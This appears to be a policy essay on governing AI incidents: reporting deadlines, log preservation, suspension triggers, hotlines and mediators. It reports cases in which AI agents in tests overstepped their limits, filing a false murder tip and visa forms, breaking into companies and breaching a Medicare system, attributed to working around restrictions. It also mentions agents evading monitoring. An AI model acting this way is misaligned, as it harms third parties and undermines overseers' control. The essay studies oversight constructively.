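A developer and a government can sometimes agree before an incident on terms they could not agree on afterwards, because neither yet knows anything about the incident that the other doesn't. In an earlier example, the two could not settle because a developer with clean records would pay at most 40, while the government, which had not read the records, wanted at least 50. A year before the incident, the developer cannot know what its records will contain. Both sides expect a court to order 60 on average, so both would accept a fixed remedy of 60.

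After the incident, a developer with clean records will want to get out of this agreement, since going to court would cost it only 40. The agreement therefore needs the backing of a law or an enforceable contract. Advance rules about notice, evidence and suspensions need the same backing, but many of the rules that existed in late 2026 were voluntary.

### When does the clock start?

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models took during tests. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip about a person it claimed to have seen near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive,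 but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. Better monitoring would help a company discover such an incident sooner, and quicker internal decisions would help it tell the police sooner after that.

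TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that Anthropic's model filed one visa form in May and 19 more in August, and that the company found all 20 in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. More than four months passed between the May filing and the notice, and Anthropic didn't know about the form for nearly all of that time.

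Faster detection would have brought notice to Philadelphia and Australia sooner than a deadline that runs from detection. If developers had been required to notify a victim within three days of discovering an incident, Philadelphia would have heard on day 75 instead of day 81, and Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach on day 57 instead of day 84. If the companies had instead detected each event within a week and then taken as long to give notice as they actually did, Philadelphia would have heard on day 16 and Australia on day 37.

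People who give different figures for the same delay may also be measuring different things. TechRadar puts Google's delay at roughly four months, from May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies, until Google confirmed the break-ins. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Both figures could be right if the second counts from the discovery of the break-ins.

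### Reporting deadlines

A legal deadline for reporting incidents takes away the developer's choice of when to disclose them. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia about the Medicare breach within 15 days of discovering it, the government would have known by 26 August, six days before Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister. A legal deadline also lets a government infer more from a developer's silence, as the deadlines in OpenAI's own framework do.

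The main laws set different deadlines. Fischer and Presta describe those in the American state laws and the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the Commission published the EU's Code of Practice, which set more precise deadlines. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | In force |
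| EU Code of Practice, as published | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

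The definitions of what a developer must report matter more than the deadlines. If an incident doesn't meet the definition, the deadline never starts, whether it is 72 hours or 15 days. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same one. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Reports under these laws also go to regulators, so a victim may still have to wait for information.

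A wider definition would produce more reports about trivial events. If there were 1,000 a year and each took an official half a day to read, the work would occupy two or three people, which even a small agency could manage. The larger problem is that early reports will often be wrong. A developer that reports within three days may name the wrong model or miss half the victims, and a plaintiff can later quote the mistake. The Code of Practice addresses this with a short first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

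### What Washington did in October

In September, the White House's unpublished framework for testing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happened before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's disclosures changed the administration's tone within days. The new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had a national security obligation to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with those affected and the public, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

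UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the statement named no penalty and no way of checking whether companies comply. The statement also cannot be why Anthropic came forward, because the company had already contacted the agencies and briefed the White House, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

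The force held its first meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael to develop ways for laboratories to send the government early warnings and regular notices of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", in the White House's words. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the meeting established the force for 120 days, so it will run until mid-February 2027. The members discussed no new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

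On 16 October, a week after the force called disclosure an obligation, NIST and two other agencies published their voluntary practices on control incidents. The agencies ask developers first to meet any legal duty to report, then to share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST's testing centre and the National Security Agency. They also ask developers to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

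Michael's appointment means that Anthropic is supposed to send its most embarrassing news through a process designed by a man who, in February, negotiated against it for the Pentagon and called its chief executive a liar. The force also has a law enforcement committee led by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Jay Clayton, who heads the force, said that Ferguson's agency or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. A developer may reasonably suspect that what it tells Michael's committee will reach Ferguson's. Written limits on how officials may use a report would reduce this fear, and a published reporting form would at least show every company what it has to disclose.

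### Logs that an outsider can read

Preserved logs address the problem of private information. If an investigator whom both sides trust can read the developer's records, the government doesn't have to guess whether they contain anything incriminating.

According to National Law Review, the October practices list material that developers should keep, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), intermediate versions, its written reasoning and the actions that safeguards rejected. Records of rejected actions can show, for example, that an agent tried something ten times before it succeeded. The practices also recommend that people verify the key facts and that developers cross-check them with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

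The victim's logs matter too, because neither the agent nor its developer wrote them, but they may be deleted too soon. TechRadar notes that organizations typically keep such logs for 90 days. Australia heard from OpenAI on day 84, so an agency that kept its logs for that long would have had six days to save the earliest ones. The logs for the May visa form would already have been gone. A government could cheaply keep its own logs for a year, and it wouldn't need anyone's consent.

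An outside investigation can help even before the investigator reads anything. In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, the evaluator investigating the incidents, Anthropic came across a separate batch that the scan had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic might have found this break-in anyway, but having to hand over complete records gave the company a reason to look again.

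Keeping everything creates legal and security problems as well as storage costs. The logs contain customers' data, which privacy rules may require a company to delete, and a stolen copy of the weights would be dangerous. Lawyers will also try to keep the company's internal investigation confidential. National Law Review notes that the practices do not mention legal privilege, and advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate so that they can keep the results confidential. An advance agreement could give the investigator the raw logs while keeping the lawyers' analysis private.

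### Who would believe the federal testing centre?

The obvious American investigator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the small testing centre within the Commerce Department. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

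The centre was already weak. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

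Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would still struggle to settle a dispute with a foreign government. The White House wants American developers to stay ahead, so Australia would have reason to doubt a report from the centre that cleared OpenAI, and would be much more likely to believe one that blamed it. A report from an investigator appointed by both sides, with the right to publish without approval, would be more convincing whether it cleared or blamed OpenAI.

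The administration has said it will not simply take companies at their word. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would need officials who can check an auditor's work, and many of them would have to come from the testing centre.

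### Should a candid report be safe?

Developers report less if their admissions are used as evidence against them, as OpenAI's own reports were in California's lawsuit. Hoefer describes research by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Reporting of near-misses depends especially on goodwill, because no victim will complain if the developer keeps quiet.

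The argument against promising developers protection is that they already face little liability. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intended the access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. If the law rarely punishes developers now, a promise of protection would remove some of the little pressure they face. It could also leave victims to pay for their own repairs.

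Which arrangements would help depends on whether the law stops victims from using a developer's incident report in court. Suppose an incident did damage worth 100. If the developer hides it, the victim has a 20% chance of finding out and winning in court, so the developer expects to lose 20. If the developer reports it and the victim can use the report in court, that chance rises to 90% and the expected loss to 90. A government that catches one hidden incident in five would need a fine for hiding of more than 70 ÷ 0.2 = 350 to offset the extra 70 the developer expects to lose by reporting.

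If the victim learns of the incident but cannot use the report as evidence, it can still investigate and sue with its own logs, with a 30% chance of winning. Reporting then costs the developer only 10 more than hiding, so a fine above 50 is enough. Complete immunity would make the fine unnecessary, but the victim would get nothing and the developer would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

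Aviation uses both kinds of protection in a limited form. American law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though injured people can still sue. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA took over that system in 1976 because pilots did not trust the regulator that could punish them. The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, has put reporting and law enforcement in the same organization.

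The task force has so far discussed legal protection mainly for victims of cyberattacks. On 12 November it considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks and weaknesses without fearing legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

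### Agreed triggers for a suspension

A trigger is an event after which a developer must suspend a model without further negotiation. Setting one in advance reduces the advantage of moving first, since a government has less reason to seize a developer's servers by surprise if the model will stop anyway. It also lets both sides avoid backing down in public, because the developer follows a rule it already accepted and the government does not have to make threats.

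The October practices recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and failures of or tampering with monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The trigger for failed monitoring is particularly useful because, if only detected misconduct could stop a model, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to monitor less.

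Another useful trigger would be a failure in the test itself. A developer could pause a run when a page or tool that the agent needs stops working, before anyone knows whether the agent will misbehave. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The visa forms fit this pattern because the model went to the real site after the practice copy failed to load. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent first tried another government site and failed.

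Triggers for suspending a model cause false alarms. Suppose a developer's monitoring fails ten times a year, and one of these failures hides a real loss of control. Suspending the model for three days each time would stop work for 30 days. Stopping only when the agent has also done something visibly strange might cut this to six days, but a careful agent could escape notice. A half-day stop for every failure, extended only if a check finds a problem, would stop work for five days plus the time needed for the real case. The check has to be reliable, and someone has to decide when the model may run again.

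Under the voluntary practices, the company's senior leaders decide whether to take a model offline. A government might want a say, especially when the incident affected its systems. The decision also affects customers, who would lose the model without warning. A hospital or ministry that relies on it needs a second supplier ready, and who pays for that is easiest to agree on when the contract is signed.

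### A number to call

A named contact in the Australian government could have saved most of the 36 hours before anyone opened OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and perhaps several of the nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office. It would not have shortened the 84 days before OpenAI wrote. A named contact helps when one side has decided to talk but cannot quickly reach someone with authority.

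During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year to reduce the risk of war. A similar link between national AI agencies would let a developer's home government warn an affected government on the day the developer reports an incident. It could also let the affected government ask whether an attack was deliberate before blaming the developer's country.

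A hotline between governments costs very little. But the developer's home government might soften or delay the news to protect its own company, so the developer should also have to tell the victim directly. A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### When to believe a mediator

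A mediator can help when each side exaggerates and neither believes the other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator may have to be biased to be believed. A mediator who cares only about peace will tell each side that its opponent is determined, whether or not this is true, because the warning makes a concession more likely. Each side knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who shares one side's interests has no reason to push that side into needless concessions, so that side can believe the warning.

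In the earlier screening example, a low-cost developer will accept a demand of 70 but not 90, and a high-cost one will accept either. The government thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer is high-cost, so it demands 90, which is worth 74 to it on average, and accepts a 40% risk of a breakdown. Suppose a mediator has spoken to the developer's bankers and now puts the chance that the developer is high-cost at either 80% or 20%.

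A mediator who only wants to avoid a fight will recommend demanding 70 whether the chance that the developer accepts 90 is 80% or 20%, so the government learns nothing. A mediator who shares the government's aims will recommend 90 if the chance is 80%, when that demand is worth 82 on average, and 70 if the chance is 20%, when a demand of 90 is worth only 58. The government can therefore believe this mediator's advice to ask for less. If the mediator reaches the higher estimate two times out of three, the government's average result rises from 74 to 78, and the risk of a breakdown falls from 40% to about 13%.

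On this logic, OpenAI would believe the US government if it warned that the European Commission was serious about a fine, because the US government does not want OpenAI to pay. The Commission would have little reason to believe the US government if it said that OpenAI could concede no more. In February, a retired general might have convinced the Pentagon that Anthropic would really walk away, but a friend of the company could not have. A dispute may therefore need two mediators, one close to each side, and adding a second makes leaks more likely. Neither mediator can make a party keep its promises, so mediation does little to solve commitment problems.

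### What have simulated crises shown?

Some people simulate AI incidents because governments cannot wait for dozens of serious real ones to learn which arrangements work. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. They drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The games all took place before the break-ins of 2026.

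For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, rather than people, play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. These results are a reason to be careful about letting such models advise leaders in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence of what people would do, since the models had nothing to lose and had learned about crises from books and articles, which dwell on the dramatic ones.

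Human players have a milder version of the same problem. Nobody in a game can lose an election, a share sale or a job, so players risk little by making threats and nothing by walking out. They have no constituents who might refuse to ratify a deal. They also know that the organizers have planned a crisis, whereas the staff of Services Australia opened an email that looked like a routine report. Because the rules, players and facilitators varied across the 43 games, the results cannot isolate the effect of one arrangement, such as a reporting deadline.

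Role-play has predicted the outcomes of conflicts better than game theory in at least one test. Kesten Green (2002) asked different groups to predict how six real conflicts ended. Game theorists were right 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%. When students acted out the parts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. The conflicts were already over and the participants chose from a short list of outcomes, which is far easier than forecasting a new kind of incident. The result still suggests that people who take on a role notice pressures that are easy to overlook in a model.

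Exercises are most useful for testing practical arrangements. The October practices recommend drills, and MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an invented incident. A developer could send a test notice to every government whose systems its agents might reach and record how long each takes to reply. This drill would probably have exposed the problem with the Services Australia inbox within an afternoon.
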